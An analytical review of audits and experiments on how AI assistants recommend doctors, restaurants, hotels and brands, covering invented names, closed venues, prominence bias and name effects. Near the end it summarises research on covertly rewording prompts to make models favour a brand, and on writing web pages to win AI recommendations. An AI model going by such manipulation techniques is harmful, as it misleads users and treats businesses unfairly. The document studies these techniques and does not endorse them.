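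The preference may come from the sources. The restaurants in Google Maps' results had even more reviews than those gpt-5.6-terra chose, and web articles about where to eat probably favour the same places. Whatever its cause, the preference puts small restaurants at a disadvantage, because one with 20 tables will collect reviews more slowly than an equally good one with 100.

### Earlier audits of surgeons

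Before Ibrahim and Zaki, researchers mostly checked whether recommended doctors existed and had the right specialty. Parikh, Oca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, tested ChatGPT 3.5, Bing and Google's Bard in April 2023. They asked the chatbots for surgeons in the 20 largest US cities who operate on the eyelids and the area around the eyes, then searched the web for each name.

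They excluded 133 of the 672 suggestions. Of these, 87 were in the wrong city and 34, about 5% of all suggestions, were people who didn't exist. The rest included retired and dead surgeons and doctors who had lost their licences. The exclusion rate was 38.3% for ChatGPT, 15.7% for Bard and 4.6% for Bing. Bing searched the web and ChatGPT 3.5 did not, which fits the later finding about search, but the products also differed in other ways.

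The wording of the request affected which specialists appeared. When Parikh and colleagues asked for an "oculoplastic surgeon", 74.7% of the individual doctors had that specialty, compared with 46.6% when they asked for "a doctor who does eyelid lifts". They treat the second result as less accurate. This seems too strict, because general plastic surgeons also do eyelid lifts and many of them were reasonable answers to the question.

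A companion audit from the same month got very different results for Bing. In *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023) asked the same three assistants for "four good ophthalmologists" in the same cities. They classed 67.5% of Bing's suggestions and 73.8% of ChatGPT's as wrong. Bing put 36 of 80 doctors in the wrong place, against 1 of 173 suggestions in the other audit. The difference is hard to explain, because ophthalmologists are more common than eyelid surgeons and should be easier to find. The paper also has an error in Bard's rate of wrong suggestions, which is 62.5% in the abstract but 97.5% by the counts in the results. Both audits are now useful mainly as history and as a warning against relying on one prompt.

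Haupt and colleagues ran a much larger audit, in which they gave ChatGPT 40,500 queries about orthopaedic surgeons in four cities. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, ChatGPT refused just over half of the queries, and fewer than half of the recommendations that Haupt's team coded were valid surgeons. The valid ones were disproportionately male and white. Ibrahim and Zaki did not examine demographics, so their finding that search improves match rates doesn't show whether search also reduces these imbalances.

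Newer assistants can do well on small tests. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?*, Gazan, Emrich and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek which doctor to see in two smaller US cities for three complaints, such as back pain that travels down the leg. All 17 of ChatGPT's recommendations were appropriate, compared with 9 of Gemini's 21 and 4 of DeepSeek's 10. DeepSeek invented five names, while Gemini's mistakes were real local doctors in the wrong specialty.

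A result of 17 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate as low as 82% by the Wilson formula. ChatGPT also got only six of nine phone numbers right, so a patient could have the right surgeon's name and still call the wrong number.

### What registers and licences prove

For most local trades, an assistant has to look for a state or city register, if there is one.

| Business or professional | Where to check in the US | What the record can show |
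|---|---|---|
| Doctors | State medical boards, Medicare's clinician file | Licence and discipline, specialty and practice address |
| Hospitals | Medicare's Care Compare | Existence and star rating |
| Nursing homes | Medicare's Care Compare | Star rating, recent abuse citations, persistently poor performance |
| Advisory firms | SEC register, or a state regulator for many small firms | Registration and disclosed misconduct |
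| Restaurants | City or county inspection records | That the place operates, and its hygiene results |
| Plumbers and electricians | State or local licensing boards, where they exist | Licence status |
| Locksmiths | Licensing boards in some states | Licence status |

A licence shows that its holder met the entry requirements, such as an exam or a period of training, and that the regulator hasn't withdrawn it. It doesn't show how well the holder works now or whether their prices are fair. The person who does the work may not be the holder, because a plumbing firm can often send employees who work under someone else's licence.

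A provider can be missing from a register for innocent reasons. A paediatrician who doesn't bill Medicare may not be in Medicare's file, and an assisted-living home won't be in its nursing-home file because that file covers only skilled nursing. Before an assistant treats a missing name as a warning, it has to check that the register covers that kind of provider and that the name isn't listed in another form.

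Clean disciplinary records are too common to help much with ranking. About 95% of the firms in the SEC's register have no disclosure, so a clean record puts a firm ahead of only one in twenty. A disclosure is far more informative, especially if the firm is small. An assistant can use it to leave the firm out or to tell the user what the regulator recorded, but it still needs another basis for choosing among the rest.

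## Audits that check recommendations against full lists of restaurants

No national register grades restaurants, but a researcher can use map data to list nearly all the restaurants in an area. The researcher can then calculate the never-recommended rate, which is the share of real businesses that an assistant never names in its answers to the test queries. An audit that only looks up the recommended names cannot measure this rate.

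Pitenin made such a list for greater Canggu and greater Ubud, two areas of Bali popular with tourists and remote workers. Google Places returns at most 20 results per search, so whenever a search reached that limit, Pitenin split the area it covered into four and searched each part. The finished list had 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars, including 70 that Pitenin added after looking up names the assistants had recommended.

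Pitenin then put 96 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity through their APIs, with web search on. Eight imagined customers, such as a backpacker on a tight budget and a family with two small children, each asked about both areas in six ways. Repeating the questions over seven days produced 2,208 answers.

At least 85.6% of the venues never appeared in any of the four assistants' recommendations. Among venues with 50 or more Google ratings, the rate was still 72.6%. Pitenin calls these figures floors because Google's list leaves out many food stalls and hotel bars that the assistants almost never name. Including them would raise the overall rate to about 93%. But more varied questions would lower it. For example, none of the eight customers wanted a birthday cake, so a bakery that makes excellent ones had little chance of appearing.

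No small group of venues dominated the answers. The most recommended, Seniman Coffee in Ubud, received 1.9% of all recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%. The assistants also differed in which venues they recommended most, with only eight venues in the top 20 of all four.

Norly, a company that sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to restaurants and hotels, funded and carried out the study. Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection, and reported results that were inconvenient for the company. For instance, Pitenin designed part of the study to test whether a listing on Foursquare, a public database of places, would help, and found no detectable benefit. Still, a finding that most restaurants are invisible to AI helps Norly's sales, as does Pitenin's advice to collect reviews.

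### Being named and being named first

Pitenin ran separate analyses of which venues the assistants named at all and which they named first. The table gives the odds ratios. For features marked with an asterisk, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature of the venue | Being named at all | Being named first |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| Number of reviews* | 1.64 | 1.30 |
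| Prices listed | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| Mentions on the web* | 1.44 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| Number of blogs and review sites covering it* | 0.90 (not significant) | 1.23 |
| Star rating* | 0.89 (not significant) | 1.17 |

If the website itself made the difference, a venue that would appear in 1% of answers without one would appear in about 1.9% with one. The website may not be the cause, because professionally run venues tend to have websites and also do other things that get them noticed.

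A higher star rating did not help a venue get named, but among the venues named, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. Pitenin's explanation is that a search-backed assistant first finds venues that people have written about, and only then can the model compare their ratings. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for brands in an audit of more than 37,000 runs. Little-known brands were mostly left out because the search didn't return them, while the best-known brands that were left out had been returned by the search but not chosen by the model.

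This account is plausible, but Pitenin saw only the finished answers and their citations, not the full set of candidates the models chose from. Pitenin also calls rating the strongest signal for the order of venues, although the number of reviews has a larger odds ratio at that stage (1.30). The analysis compares venues with similar numbers of reviews, so if good cafés attract more customers and therefore more reviews, it counts some of the effect of quality as an effect of review count.

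The assistants' citations may help explain why websites matter. The most cited site belonged to a single venue, Finns Beach Club, and received 5.3% of all citations, compared with 2.3% for Tripadvisor. A venue's own site is a good source for its menu and opening hours, but an assistant that also takes its description of the venue from there is repeating advertising.

### Restaurants that have closed

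The assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, in at most about 4% of answers. The true share could be higher, since Pitenin counted a venue as closed only after confirming the closure independently. Pitenin judged that the assistants had probably invented only one name, which appeared ten times among 12,439 mentions.

When a café closes, the reviews, blog posts and "best of" lists that mention it stay online. These mentions make an assistant more likely to recommend it, so an assistant can keep recommending a popular café long after it has shut. Search doesn't necessarily help, because the pages it finds may be as out of date as the model's training data.

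In one example from its *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, VOYGR, which sells a service that checks whether businesses are open, asked four assistants for help booking a table at Proper, a closed restaurant in Buenos Aires. It tested the assistants in seven configurations, some with search and some without, and all seven gave booking advice.

OpenAI has since announced a service that lets owners claim their business and keep its information current (*Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, November 2026). This should help with changed opening hours, but an owner who has gone out of business has little reason to log in and report it. A review platform may be more useful for closures. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reports that Yelp is licensing reviews, photos and business details to OpenAI as a source of real-time local data. Pitenin tested a model from December 2025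 through the API, so the audit can't show whether either change has helped.

An assistant can also check whether restaurants are still open before naming them. Google's records include a field for this, and looking up three restaurants takes three requests. The field may be out of date, but checking it would catch many venues that closed months or years ago.

### Five models in five American cities

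Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, ran a larger audit, mostly without search. They asked five models about 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, Chicago, Houston, New York and San Francisco. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Chen and colleagues asked each model for ten restaurants within 5 km of a neighbourhood's centre. Each request was for a person of a given age, sex and household income who lived locally, lived elsewhere in the city or was a tourist. The researchers used all 320 of these profiles for every neighbourhood and model in two experiments, for a total of nearly a million queries.

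In one experiment, the models answered from memory. They never named 94.2% of the real venues, and 31.1% of the names they gave matched no real venue. Names without a match were more common in neighbourhoods where restaurants had fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. After Chen and colleagues controlled for those and other differences, such names were also more common in richer neighbourhoods.

In the other experiment, the models had to choose ten venues from a list of 100 real ones, drawn at random from the area. Fabrication almost disappeared, but on average a model still never chose 41.5% of the venues for any of the 320 profiles. The models also tended to leave out the same venues. All five left out 18.8% of them, while Chen and colleagues would expect 2.0% if the models' omissions were independent.

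A venue's number of Yelp reviews predicted whether a model would ever choose it (odds ratio 1.39 per standard deviation), but its Yelp rating barely did (1.02). More expensive and more visited venues were also slightly more likely to be chosen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models amplify prominence more than merit. The direction of these effects is clear, but the measured features explain little of the models' choices (pseudo-R² of 0.048, where 0 means the features don't help predict the choice). Some omissions may have been sensible, because the request was for restaurants and the lists included cafés and fast-food outlets.

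This result seems to conflict with Pitenin's account, in which ratings start to matter once the model has a list of candidates. But Chen and colleagues' lists showed only names and addresses, so a model could use a rating only if it recalled it. When models can see ratings, as in experiments with hotels, the ratings strongly affect what they choose. An assistant that gets a bare list of names from a database should look up the ratings before it chooses, or it will probably favour the names it has seen most often.

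### Different restaurants for different people

Chen and colleagues also used the same 100 venues to test whether the models treated users differently. Users described as having higher incomes got more expensive and less visited restaurants. Compared with local residents, tourists got more expensive restaurants whose customers came from a wider mix of income groups. Children and teenagers got more mainstream places.

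Some of these differences could be good service. Chen and colleagues note that the differences resemble real behaviour, since people with higher incomes do travel farther to spend money and minors have less money and freedom to travel. But one person's wishes can differ from the group's average. A high earner may want a cheap bowl of noodles, and a tourist may want to eat where residents eat. If the assistant doesn't tell them what it has assumed, they can't correct it.

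The models may have been avoiding restaurants that poorer users could not afford. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and gave every user in a city the same budget. The budget was $35 to $45 a person, depending on local prices, which was enough for most venues on the lists. If affordability were the whole explanation, users with different incomes but the same budget should get equally expensive restaurants. Overall, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on assumptions about the preferences of people like the user. The budget test used only GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so newer models may respond differently.

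In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) found that the dialect of a request affected which types of restaurant models selected. They gave the models fixed lists of restaurants, balanced by cuisine, and made the same requests in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. An assistant that treats Indian English as a request for Indian food may leave out the restaurant the person would have liked best.

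An assistant can reasonably use a budget, diet or distance that the user has given. If it has only inferred something about the user, it can ask ("Do you have a price range in mind?") or include options at several prices. The user can answer a question about price in a few seconds, and the answer is much more reliable than a guess based on age or income.

### A simulated shift in spending

Chen and colleagues also estimated what would happen to restaurants if 10% of decisions about where to eat followed the models' recommendations. They used location data from mobile phones to measure each venue's current share of visits, and card-spending data to measure the typical bill. The change in a venue's visits is

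change in visits = 0.10 × (share of recommendations − share of current visits) × all visits in the neighbourhood

Suppose people in a neighbourhood make a million restaurant visits a year, and a burger outlet gets 2% of the visits but 0.5% of the recommendations. The outlet would lose 0.10 × 0.015 × 1,000,000 = 1,500 visits a year, or $18,000 at $12 a visit.

In the simulation, the average independent restaurant gained about $14,300 a year and the average McDonald's lost about $42,400. Seafood restaurants and bars gained, while fast-food outlets and cafés lost. A big chain like McDonald's can lose money even if models favour well-known places, because it has a large share of actual visits and people who ask for a restaurant recommendation rarely need to hear about it.

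That is also the main weakness of the simulation. It takes 10% of visits from every venue, which assumes that people stopping for a quick burger are as likely to consult an assistant as people planning a dinner. In practice, recommendations would probably take more customers from other sit-down restaurants and fewer from McDonald's. The simulation also gives all 320 profiles equal weight, so tourists make up a quarter of its diners in every neighbourhood. It shows what kinds of venue the models favour, but its dollar amounts are not a forecast.

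### Whether search prevents invented restaurants

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna with web search and found that search did not consistently reduce unmatched names. This seems to contradict Pitenin's audit and Ibrahim and Zaki's register audit, both of which found almost no invented restaurants in search-backed answers. The three audits differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

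| | Chen and colleagues | Pitenin | Ibrahim and Zaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with search | GPT-6 Luna | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity | gpt-5.6-terra |
| Request | Ten restaurants near a neighbourhood's centre | Venues in a tourist area for a described need | A few restaurants in a city |
| Reference list | Two place databases from 2024 | Google Places in 2026 | Google Maps in 2026 |
| Treatment of an unmatched name | Counted as invented | Investigated | Counted as not found |
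| Result with search | Inconsistent improvement | 0.08% of mentions probably invented | 0.5% of different names not found |

Whether a model names real restaurants may depend mostly on the request. A handful of famous names can be a good answer to a request for the best restaurants in Chicago. It is harder to find ten restaurants near the centre of a quiet residential neighbourhood, and Chen and colleagues asked for exactly ten, for 320 different people. A model that had found only six suitable places would have had to include places outside the area, repeat some or make some up. The results without search fit this explanation, since Ibrahim and Zaki found that 96% of the restaurants gpt-5.6-terra named were on Google Maps. Model quality also matters, because the figure for the weaker gpt-oss-120b was 70%, close to the 69% average in Chen and colleagues' audit.

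The age of the reference list particularly affects how search-backed answers are scored. If search leads a model to replace an invented restaurant with a real one that opened in 2025, the user gets a better answer, but a 2024 list counts both names as invented. The same list counts a restaurant that closed in 2025 as correct, so it also hides stale recommendations.

Chen and colleagues checked for this by adding Yelp listings from 2026. Neighbourhoods' rates of unmatched names with and without the new listings were almost perfectly correlated (0.986). This suggests that the audit correctly identified which neighbourhoods have the highest rates, but it is little evidence of how high those rates are, because the correlation would be the same if the new listings had cut every neighbourhood's rate in half.

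The matching rules also differ. Chen and colleagues required a close name match within about 10 km of the neighbourhood's centre, so they would count a real restaurant across town as invented. In Pitenin's data, 19.7% of the assistants' mentions initially matched nothing on the Bali list, and under Chen and colleagues' rule all of them would have counted as inventions. Pitenin then found that 38% of these unmatched mentions were other names for listed venues, such as nicknames and former names.

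Pitenin's 0.08% is probably too low, however, because it counts only the mentions that Pitenin had good evidence against. More than half of the unmatched mentions, or about 11% of all mentions, remained unverified. Many of these were probably real venues under unfamiliar names, but some could have been invented.

Counting each different name once, as Chen and colleagues did, can also make invented restaurants look more common than they are in the answers users get. Suppose a model gives the same nine real restaurants in 100 answers and adds a new invented one each time. Invented restaurants make up 10% of its recommendations but 92% of the different names. Ibrahim and Zaki also counted different names and still found nearly all of them, so the counting method can't be the whole explanation.

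The searches may also have differed. Chen and colleagues reached GPT-6 Luna through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, while the other two audits used the model makers' own search tools. With those tools, gpt-5.6-terra made five to seven searches for each answer.

The audits suggest that search makes invented restaurants rare when people ask about a city or a popular tourist area. It is still unclear whether this holds for little-known neighbourhoods, and checking a few hundred of GPT-6 Luna's unmatched names by hand would do much to answer that. Either way, the experiment with lists of real venues suggests that an assistant can avoid recommending invented restaurants by drawing its candidates from a current map database, or by looking up each name there before giving it to the user.

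### Vendor tests of addresses and opening hours

A real, open restaurant is still a poor recommendation if the assistant gives the wrong address. Most tests of such details come from companies that sell ways to correct them. These companies choose which businesses to test, which questions to ask and what counts as an error.

Searchable, which sells AI-visibility services, put more than 72,000 questions about British high-street shops to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. According to 365 Retail's *Nearly Two-Thirds of UK High Street Retailers Suffer from AI Chatbot Inaccuracies*, 64% of the shops had at least one false fact in the answers. The error rate per answer was lower, at one in 16. If errors were independent, 16 questions about each shop would be enough for 64% of shops to have at least one error. Postcodes were wrong in one answer in ten, and about one website in 15 was a dead link,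 a lookalike or the site of another business.

Insites' *The AI visibility benchmark* compares AI answers about 10,000 US businesses with their Google profiles. ChatGPT gave a different phone number for 30% of them and Perplexity for 39%. Some of those numbers may work, since a business can have several. Insites sells audits of this kind.

The marketing company Birdeye tested 2,400 "near me" searches in Illinois. Near Media's *Search Beats AI, Google 'Gaslighting,' Double Pack, GBP Slackers* reports that Google and Bing did best, and that the AI assistants, unlike the search engines, returned businesses that were invented, closed or far away. ChatGPT was accurate about location in cities but less accurate in more remote places.

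In VOYGR's test, the four assistants, with search on, scored between 88 and 95 out of 100 on questions about the details of a place, such as its opening hours. Gemini graded the answers, including its own, so small differences between the assistants mean little.

All of these companies benefit when the results look bad, so the exact rates deserve little trust. But the companies agree that wrong contact details are common, and an assistant can easily guard against them by linking to the business's own page for the address and hours, and by suggesting that the user call ahead if the trip is long or the visit falls on a public holiday.

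### When leaving businesses out is a fault

Several marketing companies have also published estimates of the share of businesses that AI assistants never recommend. TechNewsWorld's *Study Finds Most Restaurants Missing From AI Recommendations* reports Local Falcon's test of Google's AI answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Answers About Your Locations Are Often Wrong* gives SOCi's figure for ChatGPT, and MediaPost's *Most QSRs 'Effectively Absent' From AI-Generated Recommendations* gives a figure from Uberall.

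| Audit | Businesses | Never recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, from memory | Food venues near 304 neighbourhoods | 94.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, from a list | 100 venues per neighbourhood | 41.5% |
| Pitenin | 4,776 venues in Bali | 85.6% |
| SOCi (vendor) | 350,000 business locations | 98.8% |
| Uberall (vendor) | Restaurant locations | 83% |
| Local Falcon (vendor) | 10,000 US restaurants | 74.9% |
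| Insites (vendor) | 10,000 US businesses | 40.9% for ChatGPT, 68.8% for Perplexity |

These rates are not comparable, because each depends on how many questions the testers asked, how specific the questions were and how many names each answer contained. Insites probably got a low rate for ChatGPT because its testers asked about each business's own trade.

A high rate also doesn't show that an assistant has done anything wrong. If a perfect assistant had answered Pitenin's 96 questions with the five best venues for each, and no venue appeared twice, it would have named 480 venues and left out 90% of the market, a larger share than the real assistants left out. In the experiment with lists of 100 venues, a model that always picked the same ten would have left out 90%, well above 41.5%, whether those ten were the best or the worst.

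If the assistants had picked at random, their 9,791 recommendations in Bali would have left out only about 13% of the venues. But users wouldn't want random recommendations, because they would ignore what the users had asked for.

The never-recommended rate can't distinguish good selection from unfair omission, so the reasons for the omissions are more informative. An assistant is selecting normally when it leaves out a noisy bar for someone who wants a quiet place to work, or a café with poor reviews when it has found better ones. But it is at fault if it leaves out an equally suitable café because the café has no website. Pitenin's odds ratios suggest this happens often, since having a website was associated with being named and having a higher rating was not.

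The website may still show that a restaurant caters for allergies, and an assistant has good reason to prefer a place where it can confirm this. But if the user asked only for good coffee, a missing website is no reason to leave a café out. The assistant would do better to search a map database as well as the web, so that it can also consider venues with little written about them.

Local Falcon compared Google's AI answers with Google Maps and found that a restaurant was almost four times as likely to be missing from the AI answers as from Maps. Some of that difference comes from list length, because a map can show many more places than a short written answer.

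If an assistant always names the same one of ten equally good cafés, the user loses nothing, but the owners of the other nine may lose customers every day. Each answer is defensible on its own, but repeating it is unfair to those owners. Varying the choice among cafés of similar quality would reduce that unfairness.

An omission harms the user when the missing venue is clearly better for them. To test for this, an auditor can pick a well-rated venue that the assistant never names and ask for exactly what that venue offers, such as gluten-free breakfasts in its part of town. If the assistant then names the venue, it had probably left it out before because the earlier requests were for other things. If it still omits the venue and recommends places that don't serve gluten-free breakfasts, it is failing both the venue and the user.

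## Experiments that change what the model is shown

An audit of real restaurants can show that assistants tend to name places with many reviews, but not that the reviews are the reason, because those restaurants also tend to have websites, central addresses and press coverage. Researchers can separate these influences by inventing the businesses. In a conjoint experiment, they set the attributes of several businesses at random, show them to a model, ask it to choose one, and repeat this thousands of times.

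Suppose each list has five invented plumbers, and a coin toss decides whether each one offers a guarantee. On average, plumbers with and without a guarantee will then have the same ratings, prices and places on the list. If the model picks 25% of those with a guarantee and 15% of those without, the guarantee caused the 10-point difference. This difference, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes, is the guarantee's *average marginal component effect*.

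The experiment gives the model a list of five plumbers, so it can't show how a business gets onto that list. At this stage, a better rating doesn't help a plumber the search didn't return.

### Invented hotels and doctors

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), Baig, Gillani and Ali gave twelve models 3,024 lists of five invented four-star hotels. Each request came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), Gillani and Baig used the same design to test seven models on family doctors. An option's chance of selection averages 20%, and the table shows the change in that chance.

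| Change to the option | Hotels (points) | Doctors (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | +31.4 |
| Highest price instead of lowest | −30.0 ($249 v. $129 a night) | −20.0 ($190 v. $90 a visit) |
| Most reviews instead of fewest | +8.3 (2,100 v. 45) | +8.4 (400 v. 12) |
| Eco-certified | +11.6 | not tested |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Replies to reviews | +0.1 (no detectable effect) | +2.1 |
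| Part of a chain or hospital system | −1.8 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Listed fifth instead of first | −3.7 | −6.2 |

Models clearly use ratings when they are shown them. Each rating was equally common, so the hotel figures imply that the models chose about 6% of the hotels rated 3.9, 16% of those rated 4.3 and 38% of those rated 4.7.

The size of each effect depends on the values the researchers compared. If the most expensive hotel had cost $400, price would probably have mattered more than rating. The gaps between ratings were also large. A user choosing a plumber is more likely to see ratings of 4.7 and 4.8, and these experiments provide little evidence about that choice.

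The effect of review counts is harder to judge. With a shrunken rating that uses a market mean of 4.3 and m = 30, going from 45 reviews to 2,100 raises a 4.7-star hotel from 4.54 to 4.69 but lowers a 3.9-star hotel from 4.06 to 3.91. A model that used review counts only to judge reliability would therefore favour hotels with many reviews among the best-rated and hotels with few reviews among the worst-rated. Consistent with this, Baig and colleagues found that a high rating helped more when more reviews supported it. But the models may also treat popularity as a merit in itself, and an average effect of 8.3 points doesn't show how much each use of review counts contributes. Either way, newcomers are at a disadvantage. For a doctor, having 400 reviews instead of 12 helped as much as a $42 cut in the fee.

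*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models choices between real New York hotels, listed in shuffled order so that position contained no information about quality. Being first was still worth about $12 a night to a hotel. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, and five small open-weight models picked whichever came first 88–100% of the time. Whoever orders the search results could decide what such a model recommends. An assistant can guard against this by choosing several times, shuffling the candidates before each choice, and keeping the option that wins most often.

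The choice of model also affects which rooms are booked. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. We can't call either average wrong without knowing what the traveller wanted.

The two hotel experiments gave different results for chains. Invented hotels incurred a small penalty for belonging to a chain, as the table shows. In the experiment with real hotels, 11 of the 23 models that Kireyev could analyse preferred all five of the chains tested to a comparable independent hotel, and seven still did after Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood. The descriptions of invented hotels mentioned only "a major international hotel chain", while the real hotels appeared under their own names, so the models could draw on whatever they had learned about Hilton or Hyatt. Real hotels also differ in ways that a short description leaves out. The result for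 invented hotels is therefore weak evidence that models won't favour chains over real independents.

Asking a model why it chose a business is a poor way to find out. The models' explanations for their hotel choices mentioned list position at most 0.7% of the time. The brand appeared in up to 55% of one model's explanations, although chain membership had little effect on the choices.

Baig and Ali work for Fandaqah, a travel and hospitality company that also supplied the computing for the hotel study. Both studies used models that are now old or small, so the exact weights are probably out of date.

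### What a doctor's name changed

Gillani and Baig also gave the doctors names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. The models chose doctors with female names 2.5 points more often than those with male names. They chose doctors with South Asian names 2.9 points more often than those with White names, and the difference was 2.8 points for Hispanic names and 1.3 for Black names. East Asian names made no significant difference. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their reasons.

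These effects are small compared with the effect of ratings, and they are in the opposite direction to the discrimination found in experiments on human employers. Gillani and Baig suggest that fairness training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. Results also varied between names within each group, so part of the effect may come from familiarity with particular names.

A pilot with four Claude models found a much larger difference. The models chose 31–36% of the doctors with East Asian names and 12–19% of those with White names. All four chose from the same set of only 50 lists, so a few strong candidates with East Asian names could have produced the pattern in every model. The result should be tested on more lists. Meanwhile, an assistant can easily remove the problem by hiding the names while it compares doctors and restoring them afterwards.

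The heavy weight the model gives to patient ratings is a bigger concern, because ratings are a weak proxy for medical skill. Every invented doctor was board-certified and none had a disciplinary record, so the experiment can't show whether a model would pass over a 4.7-star doctor whom the state board had sanctioned.

The models did respond sensibly to the patient's situation. A 4.7 rating instead of 3.9 was worth $366 a visit for someone new in town and $47 for an uninsured patient paying out of pocket.

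### The advantage of a known brand

Name recognition can determine which product a model recommends when the products are otherwise the same. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, showed three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands, all with the same rating, price, review count and ingredients. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with the 67 expected by chance.

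A small difference in quality was enough to change this. With the smallest rating advantage tested, an invented brand won 64% of head-to-head comparisons on average, but the rate varied widely by model, from 92% with GPT-4o-mini to 22% with Claude Sonnet. Even with larger rating leads, the invented brand won no more than about 43% of comparisons with Claude. Chu and Hou estimate by interpolation that, on average, a lead of 0.075 stars would win half of the comparisons.

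Preferring the known brand in a tie is defensible because the model has some evidence that the brand exists and none for a newly invented name. But local businesses are often nearly tied, and always breaking ties this way would send every customer to the known firm.

The result may not transfer well from skincare to plumbing. A jar of moisturiser is the same in every shop, so a brand's reputation describes the jar that the customer will get. A national plumbing franchise may employ a different person in every town, so its name is a much weaker guide to the plumber who will turn up. The model also won't recognise most local plumbers, so recognition can't separate them. The advantage would go to the occasional franchise that it does recognise.

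Search can also remove the real brand's advantage. In a small test, Chu and Hou had a simple retrieval system pass five of the ten products to the model. The real brand's description matched the query less well than most of the others, so it never reached the model and its share fell from 100% to zero. Commercial search engines use many more signals, but the test illustrates that a model's preference for a business helps little if search leaves that business out.

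Even among brands they know, models don't always recommend the biggest. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Tapan Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then asked what they would recommend and which one they would pick. The most common answer changed in 26 categories, for example from Nike to Brooks and from Starbucks to Peet's Coffee. In three open-weight models whose training stages are public, most of the shift came during training on which of two answers people or other models prefer, although that training data contained almost no brands. A developer can therefore change which businesses a model favours without intending to.

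This only partly offsets the skincare result. Brooks is smaller than Nike, but plenty of people have written about it, and the models mostly agreed on the same alternatives. A shoe company nobody has written about gains nothing when models switch from one well-known name to another.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) looked for preferences by asking models ordinary questions instead of using fixed lists. Its test, ChoiceEval, has 2,070 questions on ten topics, written for different kinds of customer. The researchers put these questions to GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek in March 2025. All three models named Marriott more often than any other hotel chain. It appeared in the top five in 77% of GPT-4o's answers, 64% of Gemini's and 43% of DeepSeek's. GPT-4o and Gemini also named American companies and places far more often than European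 ones.

Some of the American tilt may be reasonable. Rienecker and colleagues compare the models' weekend destinations with the cities that receive most international visitors, but someone asking in English about a weekend away may well be an American who wants to drive there. A tilt between countries also can't affect a choice between two plumbers in the same town, though it could affect someone deciding which country to visit for dental work. The preference for Marriott is closer to the problem of choosing a local business, but the models were asked about hotel *chains*, which excludes family-run guesthouses.

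### Small changes in wording

*LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that replacing a few words in a request with synonyms could raise the chance that a model mentioned a chosen brand by as much as 78 percentage points. People shown the altered requests did not notice anything wrong. The paper studied a possible attack in which a service that suggests prompts to users secretly favours a brand. The researchers searched many candidate wordings (6,144 for one request) for those that worked best, so 78 points is close to a worst case and is weak evidence of how much answers differ when two people happen to phrase a question differently.

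Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, measured the ordinary case with newer models that searched the web. They compared two answers by dividing the number of names that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. For example, two three-name lists that share two names score 2/4, or 0.5.

| Pair of requests | Average overlap |
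|---|---|
| Same wording, asked twice | 0.50–0.61 |
| Same meaning, different wording ("best" v. "top") | 0.29 |
| Added requirement, such as a region or type of customer | 0.14 |

If the lists are equally long, 0.29 means they share about 45% of their names, compared with 67–76% when somebody repeats the question exactly. More reasoning made no meaningful difference. The low overlap in the last row isn't necessarily a fault, since a new requirement should change the answer. The authors work for Unusual, a company in this market, and they criticise the tracking tools that other companies sell. The questions were mostly about software, professional services and consumer products, so the figures for plumbers could differ.

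Recommendations that change with the wording of a request can spread work among equally good plumbers, but a change in wording may also replace a good plumber with a poor one. A user who asks only once can't tell whether this has happened. An assistant could search with several versions of the request, pool the results and compare all the candidates by the same standard. Keeping only the names that recur in the results would be simpler but would favour the most visible firms.

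Dialect can have a similar effect. In the restaurant experiment from *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Llama 3.1 70B picked more Indian restaurants out of 20 when the request wasn't in Southern American English: 5.9 more when it mixed Hindi and English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. The larger gpt-oss model showed no significant difference, so developers can avoid this effect. The requests also differed in more than dialect, since one asked for "a good place to eat" in American English and "tasty food" in the mixed version.

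### Text written to win recommendations

A business can also change what the model reads through *generative engine optimization*, which means writing web pages so that AI answers use them more. A 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term, and marketers often repeat its finding that such rewriting can raise visibility by up to 40%.

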